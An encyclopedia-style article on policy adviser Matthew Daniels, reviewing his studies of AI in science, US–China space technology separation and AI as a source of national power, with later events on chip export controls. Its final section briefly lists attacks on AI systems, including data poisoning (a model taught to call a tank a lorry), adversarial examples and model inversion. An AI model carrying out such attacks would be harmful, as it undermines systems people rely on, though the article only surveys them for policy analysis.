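# Matthew Daniels on AI, national power and US–China technology competition

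## Daniels's career and his research at CSET

Matthew Daniels is an American engineer and policy adviser who has worked on spacecraft at NASA, on artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Department of Defense and on space security at the White House. Between government posts, he was a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, where he co-wrote two studies of AI published in 2021. One measured how far AI had spread through the sciences, and the other examined how AI changes national power, meaning a state's relative ability to get what it wants in international affairs. The third main source for his views on US–China competition is a 2020 report on separating the two countries' space technology.

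Daniels oversaw the Pentagon's AI research portfolio before he wrote about AI at CSET, and he had returned to government by the time the second study appeared. The texts are not official, and Daniels and Chang (2021) state in *National Power After AI* that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the US government.

### NASA and the Pentagon

Daniels studied physics at Cornell and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in engineering at Stanford. He began his career as a research engineer at NASA. His work there covered probability theory, new science missions and stochastic control (steering systems whose behaviour is partly random), according to the Department of Defense's undated biography, *Matthew Daniels*. He also designed spacecraft and handled special projects for the director of NASA Ames, the agency's centre in Silicon Valley, according to an early version of *Matthew Daniels*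 by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where he held a fellowship. He later joined the NASA Administrator's strategy staff.

In his first known Pentagon post, he advised the Director of Net Assessment on space programmes and AI. Net assessment is the long-term comparison of rival states' strengths and weaknesses. Unlike ordinary intelligence work, it also examines the home country, including its weak points. The Pentagon has had an office for this since 1973. The director's job, as defined in a directive reproduced in *Office of Net Assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, is to compare the standing, trends and future prospects of US military capabilities with those of other countries. The office was always small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at about a dozen staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited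 it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead (CNAS, 2025). The think tank was defending the office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just moved to close.

Hegseth's memo of 13 March 2025 reassigned all employees of the Office of Net Assessment and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The same day, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* that the Pentagon's spokesman had promised to rebuild the office around the department's priorities. What happened next is less clear. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the office was restored on a smaller budget, but the Department of Defense (2026) still listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its June list of key officials. The official list carries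 more weight, though it covers posts and may not settle whether anyone still does the work.

The office ran a study of AI in the summer of 2016, and Daniels and Chang write that their own later work "benefitted directly" from it. In an endnote they trace one idea to Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who raised it in July 2016 in a discussion by the review board of a Defense Department summer study, evidently the same one. The idea is that machines have begun to help people with cognitive labour in new and organised ways, much as the machines of the Industrial Revolution helped with physical labour. Daniels and Chang concede that this is an old thought about AI, but they base their main historical comparison on it. It is unclear from the two notes what Daniels himself did in the study, or how much of his later argument was already in it.

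He then became the Pentagon's first Technical Director for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. The post was in the research and engineering office, whose head, an under secretary of defense, acts as the department's chief technology officer. According to the department, he oversaw the AI research portfolio, planned future capabilities, dealt with the research organisations of allied countries and advised the under secretary. The post was in research management and did not put him in charge of how the armed forces used AI in the field.

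### CSET and the return to government

The department gives no dates for the directorship, but it fairly clearly came before his fellowship at CSET. CSET's *Matthew Daniels* lists it as an earlier job, and so does Georgetown Space's *Dr. Matthew Daniels*, a profile from his time on the university's research faculty. Georgetown established CSET in January 2019 to study the security effects of emerging technologies, chiefly AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and to give policymakers nonpartisan analysis. His fellowship therefore falls between that month and July 2021, when *National Power After AI* came out with a note that he had already left for a government position. According to CSET, he also served as a senior expert in the Office of the Secretary of Defense during his fellowship.

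Daniels's documented contribution to CSET's research is the two AI studies, both of which list him as first author. The available sources don't support crediting him with the centre's wider programme or any particular government decision.

By February 2023 he was assistant director for space security and special projects at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He held that title when he appeared on The Planetary Society's podcast *Space Policy Edition* (2023) to explain the first US science and technology strategy for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. He had chaired the group that wrote the strategy. Space Symposium 365's speaker biography, *Dr. Matthew Daniels*, gives the same title beside panels from April and May of that year. It is uncertain whether this was the government job he had taken by July 2021 or a later one.

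Daniels appears to have worked in net assessment a second time, though the date is unclear. The later version of CISAC's profile, *Matthew Daniels*, in circulation by February 2026, puts his White House work in the past tense and describes him as a former *senior* adviser to the Director of Net Assessment on space and nuclear security. His earlier post covered space and AI. The later profile also lists two Defense Department medals, while the 2023 biography lists one. The additional medal is consistent with a return to the Pentagon after the White House but does not prove it.

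In 2026 he was an adjunct professor at Georgetown with research affiliations at MIT and Stanford, and he split his time between Washington and New York. Georgetown University's *Matthew Daniels* lists all his government roles as past and names no other current employer. His stated field is now space and technology strategy, and no talk, interview or article by him on AI has been found from after July 2021.

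### The data brief of May 2021

The earlier of the two CSET studies, *Machine Intelligence for Scientific Discovery and Engineering Invention* (Daniels, Toney and colleagues, 2021), is a short measurement paper. Daniels and his colleagues wanted to know which disciplines AI would affect first, and whether the effects would stay confined to a few, such as materials science and biomedicine. Of his co-authors, Autumn Toney was a data analyst at CSET, Melissa Flagg was another senior fellow there, and Charles Yang was a graduate student in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley.

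Daniels and colleagues begin with examples of machine learning in science. A deep learning system had just predicted the three-dimensional structure of proteins to within the width of an atom, major progress on a problem some fifty years old. Other researchers had used machine learning to find new classes of antibiotics that work against drug-resistant bacteria, to spot planets that earlier searches of telescope data had missed, and to shorten MRI scans. Some of these examples are weaker evidence of discovery than others. Physicists at MIT, for instance, built a system that recovered 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but those equations were already known and the data were simulated. Daniels and colleagues treat all of the examples as illustrations and turn to publication data to see whether they reflect a trend.

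The data come from a CSET collection that merges four scholarly databases, one of them Chinese, and covers roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific publications. CSET's software sorts the papers into research clusters, which are groups of papers with direct citation links to one another. It doesn't use information about who works with whom, so a cluster can include papers from several disciplines. A classification model that other CSET researchers had built labels each paper as AI-related or not. Each cluster is also labeled with one of 19 broad fields, from art to sociology, based on how Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the four databases, classifies most of its papers.

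With the labels in place, the method is a series of filters:

| Filter applied | Clusters left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All research clusters | 126,925 | |
| At least 10 percent of papers are AI-related | 5,221 | 4.1% |
| Main field is not computer science | 1,170 | 22% |
| Growth of at least 20 percent a year over the last three years | 340 | 29% |
| Growth of at least 100 percent a year | 50 | 15% |

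The 340 fast-growing clusters contain 308,208 papers, and the 50 fastest contain 39,488. The growth thresholds are demanding, since growing 20 percent a year for three years multiplies a quantity by about 1.7, and doubling every year over the same period multiplies it by eight. Engineering, mathematics and medicine supply the most clusters at both thresholds. Chemistry, biology, materials science, environmental science and psychology also appear, and the fastest 50 clusters still span a wide range of fields.

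That answers the question about breadth reasonably well. By 2021 AI was part of fast-growing work in many fields, and this finding holds whatever caused the growth. However, a cluster is labelled engineering or mathematics if most of its papers are in that field, and it may still include a large minority of computer science papers. Two of the three leading fields are also closely related to computing, so AI had probably spread less far than the phrase "far beyond computer science" implies. Medicine and psychology are better evidence of how far it had spread.

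### Did AI cause the growth?

Daniels and colleagues open by claiming that AI "is driving new discoveries and advancements", and they describe the brief as a first step towards understanding how AI has begun to accelerate growth across disciplines. In their findings section, they write more carefully that AI is "entwined with" growth, and the filters can support only this weaker claim.

The main gap is the lack of a comparison group. Of the AI-related clusters outside computer science, 29 percent grew by at least 20 percent a year, but the main text doesn't give the same figure for the 121,704 clusters below the 10 percent AI threshold, so readers can't tell whether 29 percent is high. If 5 percent of those clusters grew as fast, AI-related clusters would be almost six times as likely to grow quickly, which would be a striking association. But about 6,100 fast-growing clusters would then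 have little or no AI in them, against 340 with it, so AI would be present in only a small part of the growth of science as a whole. If the rate among the other clusters were also 29 percent, there would be no association.

Even a good comparison group would not show whether AI caused a field's growth. Fields with new money and plentiful data attract more papers, and they attract machine-learning specialists for the same reasons. Battery research, which provides two of the paper's examples, could well have grown quickly without any AI because of demand for electric vehicles. If the three-year window ran into 2020, the pandemic would also have increased the number of papers in parts of medicine. The paper mentions a collection of more than 400,000 articles on the COVID-19 virus and related viruses.

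The 10 percent threshold is also low. If a cluster's output rose from 100 papers a year to 173, and AI papers made up a tenth of the final year's total, those 17 papers would account for less than a quarter of the increase, even if there were none at the start. AI might have sped up the other papers indirectly, for example through software that researchers used but didn't write about, but counting AI-related papers can't detect that, and it doesn't measure discoveries.

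A stronger design would match clusters by field, age and size, record the share of AI papers at the start, and compare the clusters' later growth. Daniels and colleagues fairly call their work "an initial look". The 340 clusters do not measure how much AI had accelerated science by 2021. The brief also does not show the US–China balance, because the clusters are global and the authors do not break them down by country.

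### What the authors recommended

The policy argument starts from the premise that a nation's security, health and economy depend partly on the inventions it can readily use. Competitiveness in AI and wider leadership in science are therefore complementary aims for the United States. Daniels and colleagues address five proposals to large research organisations inside and outside the US government:

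- Train more scientists and engineers in AI alongside their own discipline. The model is an existing Department of Energy fellowship in computational science, which the government could adapt to AI and computing more broadly.
- Open up publications and data in formats that software can read. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health might make this a condition of their grants.
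- Pay for shared tools that let scientists use AI cheaply, for example pre-trained models with scientific knowledge already built in.
- Give AI researchers more scientific problems and datasets to work on. The precedent is the Grand Challenges run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which helped to start the development of today's autonomous vehicles.
- Work with allies, the United Kingdom and Japan in particular.

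Most of this holds without the causal claim. If researchers in many fields are already using AI, then training and shared tools already have potential users, whatever made those fields grow. The case for spending on AI rather than on other ways of speeding up research is weaker, because it needs an estimate of AI's effect that the brief does not contain.

The proposal on allies had a recent precedent. In February 2020 the Defense Department paid for a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London, where researchers from the three countries backed a challenge to build AI systems that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries. The Japanese scientist Hiroaki Kitano had proposed such a goal in 2016 and is thanked in the brief for the early vision. Daniels's job at the Pentagon had included dealing with allied research organisations, although the brief does not name the workshop's organisers.

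## The 2020 report on separating US and Chinese space technology

Tsien Hsue-shen, one of the founders of China's space programme, spent the first two decades of his career in the United States. He came in the 1930s to study at MIT, worked at Caltech and with the founders of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and joined a US mission to Germany after the Second World War to survey Nazi V-2 rocket facilities. He then faced years of accusations that he belonged to the Communist Party, and the US government deported him in 1955. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, later called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In China, Tsien helped develop the country's first ballistic missiles, first satellite and first anti-ship missile system.

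Daniels (2020), in *The History and Future of US–China Competition and Cooperation in Space*, opens with the case of Tsien because it shows how efforts to control a rival's access to technology can go wrong. The case is an awkward comparison for export controls, the laws that restrict the sale or sharing of listed technologies abroad, because they are meant to keep expertise at home and deporting Tsien sent it to China.

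The report is Daniels's fullest treatment of technology competition with China. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory commissioned it for a series on technology separation, which means cutting research, trade and operational links between two countries' technology sectors. According to the press report *China vs the US*, it came out in October 2020. Daniels was then at CSET and also advising the Pentagon. He asks what the United States should do about civil and commercial space, leaving out military programmes. The two countries already had almost no direct links in these areas. China had restrictions, including secrecy rules and a ban on transferring rocket technology without official approval, but Daniels attributes most of the separation since about 2000 to two American barriers.

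### The satellite export controls

President Reagan had allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. Two of those launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, took part in the Chinese review of the failures. A congressional committee later found that some of the information exchanged was about rockets, which use much of the same technology as missiles, and that this went beyond what the Commerce Department had approved. Both companies paid heavy fines.

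Congress went further in the 1999 defence authorisation act, moving satellite technology to the US Munitions List and so bringing it under the State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). China had prompted the change, but the new rules applied to every country. They also defined satellite technology so loosely that officials enforced them on almost anything connected with space. One American company sent security officers to Russia with an aluminium satellite stand that looked just like a coffee table. Scientists risked personal penalties for discussing certain details of a research satellite with foreign colleagues. Insurers, most of them based abroad, needed controlled information to set premiums.

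European governments kept treating satellites as ordinary dual-use goods, and European companies saw an opportunity. By 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space was developing "ITAR-free" communications satellites, which avoided the American rules. It doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004, and in 2005 it launched its first ITAR-free satellite on a Chinese rocket. That year the European Space Agency concluded that it could not feasibly cooperate on a NASA Mars rover because of ITAR.

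Daniels also cites market shares from a 2007 assessment by the US defence and commerce departments:

| Period | US share of satellite manufacturing | US share of commercial communications satellites launched | European share of the same launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 63% | 84% | 9% |
| 1999–2001 | 52% | 79% | 11% |
| 2002–06 | 42% | 65% | 23% |

He warns in a note that these numbers "remain contentious". Manufacturing data often record a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, though the customer may have ordered it years earlier, and export rules are not the only influence on sales. He still considers the overall effect clear. The timing problem is more serious than he allows. A large communications satellite usually takes two years or more to build, so customers had probably ordered many of those launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. The first fall, from 63 to 52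 percent, is therefore poor evidence that the controls hurt sales. The later fall to 42 percent is better evidence, but according to the assessment itself, some foreign competitors grew because their own governments wanted a domestic industry. American companies very likely lost business because of the controls, but these figures don't show how much.

Reforms that took effect in 2014 loosened the controls for many countries, especially European allies, but left the restrictions on China unchanged. If the controls had caused much of the loss, the US share among European customers should have partly recovered afterward. Daniels gives no figures for those years.

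### The Wolf Amendment

The second barrier concerns contacts between governments. The head of China's space agency visited NASA in 2004. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, went to China in 2006 but cut his trip short when he learned that his hosts would limit his access to a launch centre. His successor, Charles Bolden, went in 2010. In 2011 Congress passed a clause written by Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and objected to China's human rights record.

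The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend money on any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorises it. The agencies can also proceed with an activity if they certify to Congress that it poses no risk of passing on information that matters to national or economic security. They have rarely used this exception. In 2019 NASA coordinated with Beijing so that an American lunar orbiter could photograph a Chinese spacecraft's landing site on the far side of the Moon.

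*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) sets out both sides of the dispute over how restrictive the law is in practice. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, points out that the law lets NASA meet Chinese officials in multilateral settings and doesn't cover the weather agency or the armed forces, which send China warnings of possible collisions in orbit. Dan Hart, a former space-industry executive, replies that the paperwork and the threat of a political fight discourage NASA's leaders from even proposing projects. Hart's argument better explains why there has been so little cooperation despite the law's working exception, although China's own reluctance would have the same effect.

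### Costs, benefits and a conditional conclusion

Daniels weighs the two barriers separately, since Washington could change one without the other. His main entries are these:

| Barrier | Country | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | United States | Less technology reaches Chinese military programmes; US launch companies get more business | Possibly stronger Chinese competitors later; harder cooperation with allies; fewer launch options for US firms |
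| Export controls | China | An incentive to become self-sufficient; launch sales to Europe | Less access to advanced US technology; fewer research partners |
| Limits on civil contacts | United States | Chinese forces learn less about US operations; no appearance of approving Beijing's policies; lower cybersecurity risk | Less insight into Chinese plans; rivals may build coalitions without Washington; no channel for managing incidents |
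| Limits on civil contacts | China | More opportunity to lead international projects | No prestige from working with NASA; less knowledge of US management methods |

Daniels ranks the loss of strategic information first among the disadvantages to the US of limiting civil contacts. NASA is an open agency, so China already knows a great deal about it, while outsiders know little about decision-making in China's programme. China also mixes civil and military work, so contact with its civil programme might reveal something about its military plans. NASA could pursue such contact at fairly low risk because the US military and intelligence space programmes are separate organisations. But Daniels calls China's willingness to share "highly uncertain", so the US may not be losing any information by limiting contacts. The lack of a working channel between the agencies is a stronger objection to separation,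 since both countries lose if their spacecraft collide or if one misreads the other's manoeuvre.

Daniels thinks continued separation is probably better if the main US goal is primacy in space. If leaders care more about setting the terms of international cooperation and lowering the risk of conflict, he recommends relaxing the restrictions somewhat, mostly in civil space. He lists possible steps in order of technical depth, from visits by programme leaders and exchanges of orbit-tracking data to jointly crewed laboratories. Extending the 2014 export reforms to China would be the simplest way to reopen commercial links, but he judges it "politically implausible at best".

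The link between primacy and separation is less obvious than it looks, because Daniels also doubts that separation can keep Chinese technology weak for long. Separation supports primacy mainly through the launch business. As long as American-made satellites cannot fly on Chinese rockets, their owners have to buy launches elsewhere, often from American companies. This helps the US launch industry, though how much depends on how cheap and reliable Chinese rockets become.

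### Could controls strengthen China's industry?

Daniels expected the separation to keep slowing China in the near term, but less and less. In the 1990s China's space industry was weak, and American decisions could greatly affect it. By 2020 China had European suppliers and increasingly capable satellites of its own, and small-satellite technology had spread around the world, so the loss of American components hurt it less each year.

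Chinese satellite builders still had an incentive to replace American parts, since a company that cannot buy them has to find domestic or European ones. Domestic suppliers gain customers, revenue and experience, and American competitors cannot take the business back while the controls last. Eventually some of those suppliers may be good enough to compete abroad. On this account, a control can work as intended for several years and still leave the rival with a stronger industry, so early judgements will tend to favour the control. People now make the same argument about AI chips.

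The mechanism is plausible, but the report's best evidence for it comes from Europe, which already had an advanced satellite industry and was an American ally. That evidence doesn't show how much faster Chinese suppliers grew because of the controls. China also had other reasons to expand its industry. In 2014 its government opened satellite launch and remote sensing to private investment, and more than half of the commercial space companies operating there by 2020 had started after that. Daniels suggests that Washington's work with companies like SpaceX partly inspired Beijing's policy of combining civil and military technology. Imitation of American success may explain as much of the growth as American restrictions do. Daniels calls the net results for China "uncertain".

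Cheng makes a similar objection to critics of the Wolf Amendment. Hart believes that excluding China from the International Space Station strengthened its resolve to build its own. But Beijing had planned a station since 1992, almost twenty years before the amendment, and its leaders had treated space as a national priority since the 1950s. Exclusion therefore did not give China the ambition, though it may still have made China work faster or sent more contracts to Chinese firms.

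### The case for strict separation

Those who want to keep the barriers worry most that NASA would be dealing with the Chinese military. According to Cheng, who had read an early draft of Daniels's report, the People's Liberation Army staffs all of China's space infrastructure, and the officer in charge of human spaceflight also runs the military's equipment department. NASA would in effect be working with an organisation that conducts cyber espionage against the United States. Cheng also expects little in return, since China keeps even its total space spending secret. He adds that cooperation in space usually follows better relations rather than creating them. Russia, for example, joined the International Space Station only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

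Daniels had already conceded much of this. He thought the Chinese military could probably make quick use of nearly everything the country does in space. Chinese secrecy had frustrated two NASA administrators, and Europe had apparently received no meaningful transparency from its own projects with China. He proposed starting with limited exchanges and insisting on transparency, reciprocity and mutual benefit. If China failed to deliver, the United States would have given away little.

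To assess the risk of technology transfer, Daniels looks to the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The Soviets preferred to test systems by flying them without a crew, while the Americans built elaborate test facilities on the ground. Each side kept its own methods, which persuaded NASA's staff that the risk was manageable. The precedent is weaker for China because, as Daniels reports, China regularly sought European partners to obtain new technology.

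The objections are therefore strong against joint hardware and staff exchanges but much weaker against sharing tracking data, especially since the US military already sends China collision warnings.

### The forecasts against events in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Daniels wrote that American reusable rockets were a generation ahead of Chinese ones, "a sustainable lead of probably five to six years for the next decade". He noted that no public data showed China landing a booster after flight. That changed on 10 July 2026, when a net on a platform at sea caught the first stage of a Long March-10B on the rocket's maiden flight, according to Zhang's report for Chinese state media, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch* (2026). On 19 August the private company LandSpace landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 on the ground in Gansu province, according to *China becomes first to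 recover orbital rockets using two methods* (2026).

SpaceX had first recovered an orbital booster in December 2015, according to *China achieves first controlled recovery of reusable rocket booster after SpaceX* (2026). Daniels was right that the lead would last, but the gap between the two countries' first recoveries was ten years and seven months, nearly twice the estimate. If the lead had been five to six years, China would have landed a booster by the end of 2021. The forecast would be much more accurate if it meant five to six years from 2020, though its wording doesn't favour that reading.

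China had still not shown that it could reuse a booster. It planned to fly the recovered Long March stage again by the end of 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*). It is unclear whether it has done so. These landings are also weak evidence on the 1999 controls, because the United States had restricted launch technology before then.

Daniels was right that China would have a working space station in the 2020s. By July 2025 its Tiangong station was in full operation, and China was leading plans for a lunar research station with a group of partner countries separate from NASA's Artemis programme, as Hart describes. This fits the warning that China would build coalitions without the United States. Daniels had also suggested that European and Russian agencies might join China's station in Earth orbit, but the list of partners for the lunar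 station doesn't show whether they have.

The Wolf Amendment was still in force in late 2025 and had become stricter than the 2011 original. By 2025 it also covered the National Space Council, and the FBI had to review each certification. NASA needed such a certification before American scientists could seek access to Moon samples from a Chinese mission. Hart wrote in *Why It Is Time For U.S.-China Civil Space Cooperation* (Aviation Week & Space Technology, 2025) that there was "almost no detectable civil space dialog" between the countries. Congress has to renew the law annually, and its status for 2026 is less certain.

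The White House has since made fairly clear which of Daniels's two goals it has chosen. According to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, on 18 August 2026 it released the first national security science and technology strategy since 1995. The *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) names space as one of three priority areas for military dominance, along with undersea warfare and AI, and calls for "clear technological superiority" there. It lists reusable launch and access to the region around the Moon among the critical space technologies. It proposes no civil space programme with China. By Daniels's reasoning, a government with that aim of superiority should probably keep the separation.

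The strategy does share Daniels's preference for competing from American strengths. Under it, agencies should avoid contests in which a rival can answer a US move with less effort. It also allows for mutual restraint in some areas, citing the ban on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. A policy of superiority can therefore leave some room for agreements to reduce the risk of conflict, though Daniels's two-way choice makes that combination harder to see. He had worked in the White House office responsible for the strategy, but there is no evidence that he contributed to it.

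Export policy is also moving in a direction consistent with his work. The strategy includes a promise to remove outdated controls that hold back American companies and their work with allies. Two days later, the White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December 2026, to update export controls, as appropriate, so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners.

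## National Power After AI, 2021: how AI changes the sources of power

*National Power After AI* is about which resources make a country powerful and how AI might change them, whereas the space report assumed that one industry was important and considered how far two countries should separate within it. Daniels wrote the paper with Ben Chang, and they call it "a first step". Chang had just written an MIT dissertation on AI and the US–China balance of power, and according to CSET he was the centre's first Andrew W. Marshall Fellow. Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment for four decades, and Daniels and Chang draw on a memo he wrote in 1994.

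### Why there is no single measure of power

Scholars have long wanted a number that would show, without a war, which of two states is stronger. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the field of international relations, listed nine elements of power in 1948: geography, resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, morale, diplomacy and government. Others tried to turn such lists into formulas, and a 2011 survey that Daniels and Chang cite counted 69 of them. One widely used index combines a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The political scientist Michael Beckley prefers GDP multiplied by GDP per person, because a large but poor country has heavy burdens as well as assets.

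Daniels and Chang reject the search for a universal measure of national power because power depends on the kind of contest. An army that is good at large conventional battles may be bad at fighting insurgents. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime.

Japan lost the war, as the output figures would have predicted, so the Japanese example is weaker evidence than it seems. Crude measures may predict the winner of a long war fairly well, but be a poor guide to which countries can cause serious trouble before it ends. A better reason for scepticism is that the sources of power change. Steel production was a sensible measure in 1938, but it is little use for judging a country's ability to use AI.

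### Innovation as a change of environment

Daniels and Chang compare a major innovation, once many countries have adopted it, to a volcanic eruption or the start of an ice age. The new conditions help some states and hurt others, depending on the population, resources, institutions and policies they already have. A trait that used to be a handicap may become an advantage. States then adapt at different speeds, and their relative power shifts. The changes fall into three groups:

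| Effect | Meaning | Historical example | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New elements | A resource or ability begins to count towards power | Railways, combustion engines and nuclear weapons made steel, oil and uranium important | Compute; organisations that can manage data and AI security |
| Changed factors | An existing source of power becomes more or less important | Mongol cavalry, modern navies and ballistic missiles made distance and oceans weaker protection | Population counts for less, scientists and engineers for more |
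| Altered goals | States pursue different intermediate aims on the way to security and wealth | After industrialisation, states could grow rich by raising productivity instead of conquering land | Tighter social control and information warfare become more tempting |

New elements and changed factors overlap, since armies needed steel long before railways existed. The comparison with climate is also limited, because no country can keep an ice age away from a rival. In US–China competition, the United States and its allies make the best AI chips and can refuse to sell them to China.

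An invented example, which is not the authors' formula, shows how a changed factor could reverse a ranking. State A scores 10 on population and 4 on scientists, and state B scores 3 and 8. Suppose that population has a weight of 0.6 and scientists 0.4:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6
- B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0

If an innovation lowers the weight of population to 0.2 and raises that of scientists to 0.8, B moves ahead although neither country has changed:

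- A: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2
- B: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.0

Whether the order changes depends on how far the weight shifts. A stays ahead as long as population has a weight above about 0.36, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would not change the order. Daniels and Chang predict the direction in which AI will shift each factor, but they give no weights, and without weights nobody can work out who gains overall. The example also leaves out new elements, altered goals and how factors depend on one another. For instance, scientists may add little without computers.

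### Compute

According to Daniels and Chang, a state needs four things to adopt AI well: data, AI specialists, compute and organisations that have adapted to the technology. They concentrate on compute and organisations.

The main figure for compute in "National Power After AI" comes from a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. The analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The figure describes the 2010s and is no guide to later growth, because nine more years at that rate would have multiplied the total by more than three billion, far beyond what chip factories could supply.

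The broader claim, that compute would become a basic ingredient of national power, has held up better. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The Pentagon is short of compute. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

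Yet the size of the largest training runs has become a poorer guide to who is ahead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because a smaller, less visible cluster of chips might be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

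Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and there is a good reason why both statements can be true. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

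In this model, doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that progress depends on compute as well as labour. This implies that a country with few chips also falls behind in algorithms, because it can run fewer experiments. Compute therefore remains a source of power mainly through the research it makes possible, even when a single training run is fairly cheap.

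### Controls on AI chips

Daniels and Chang noted that the tools and materials for making the most advanced AI chips were concentrated in the United States and allied countries. They added that compute "can flow more easily than many traded goods", which they saw as an opportunity for partnerships. A country with large data centres can share its processing power with an ally without shipping hardware.

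The same property makes chip controls hard to enforce. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department responded on 16 November 2026 with a 132-page rule that makes data centres and chip exporters investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It took effect three days later, so it is too early to judge.

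Meanwhile, Washington was allowing some direct sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, to China. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve such sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

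These policies conflict. If compute matters as much as Daniels and Chang thought, selling H200s to China gives away an advantage, as Janet Egan and James Sanders argue in work summarised by CNAS (2026). Supporters of sales can reply that controls give Chinese suppliers a protected market, a concern Daniels raised about satellites. The case for restricting chips is probably stronger than it was for satellites, because satellites had capable European makers from the start and the allies still dominate advanced chipmaking. But better algorithms let China do more with the chips it has, so controls are more likely to delay its progress than to stop it.

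### Organisations and the safety of AI systems

A state can have all the resources it needs and still fail to use them. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. Many European militaries declined to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after his victories, because such armies threatened the existing hierarchy. Medium-sized powers may adapt to rapid change faster than large ones.

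For AI, Daniels and Chang expect two abilities to matter most. One is managing data. Owning many sensors is of little use until someone has labelled, cleaned and combined what they record, and the process needs constant monitoring because attackers may interfere with it. The other is managing the dangers of AI systems themselves, and here Daniels's concerns about AI safety are at their clearest:

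- Deep learning models are hard to interpret, so engineers may not know why a system works or when it will fail.
- In a data poisoning attack, an adversary alters the training data and the model learns the wrong lesson. It might learn, say, to classify a certain tank as a lorry.
- An adversarial example leaves the training alone. The attacker shows a finished system an image or sound that makes it malfunction.
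- Model inversion lets an outsider reconstruct training data, which may be private or classified.
- Automated systems may interact in ways nobody planned, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points and recovered within minutes.

Daniels and Chang borrow the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan's comparison of large AI systems to bridges built before civil engineering was a rigorous discipline. They recommend developing such a discipline for AI and investing in military testing, but they do not expect governments to wait for that discipline before using AI. They predict that AI in the 2020s and beyond will resemble information technology in the 1990s, so valuable that people will use it despite serious flaws. They worry about accidents and hostile attacks but do not discuss AI systems that pursue aims their operators never gave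 them.

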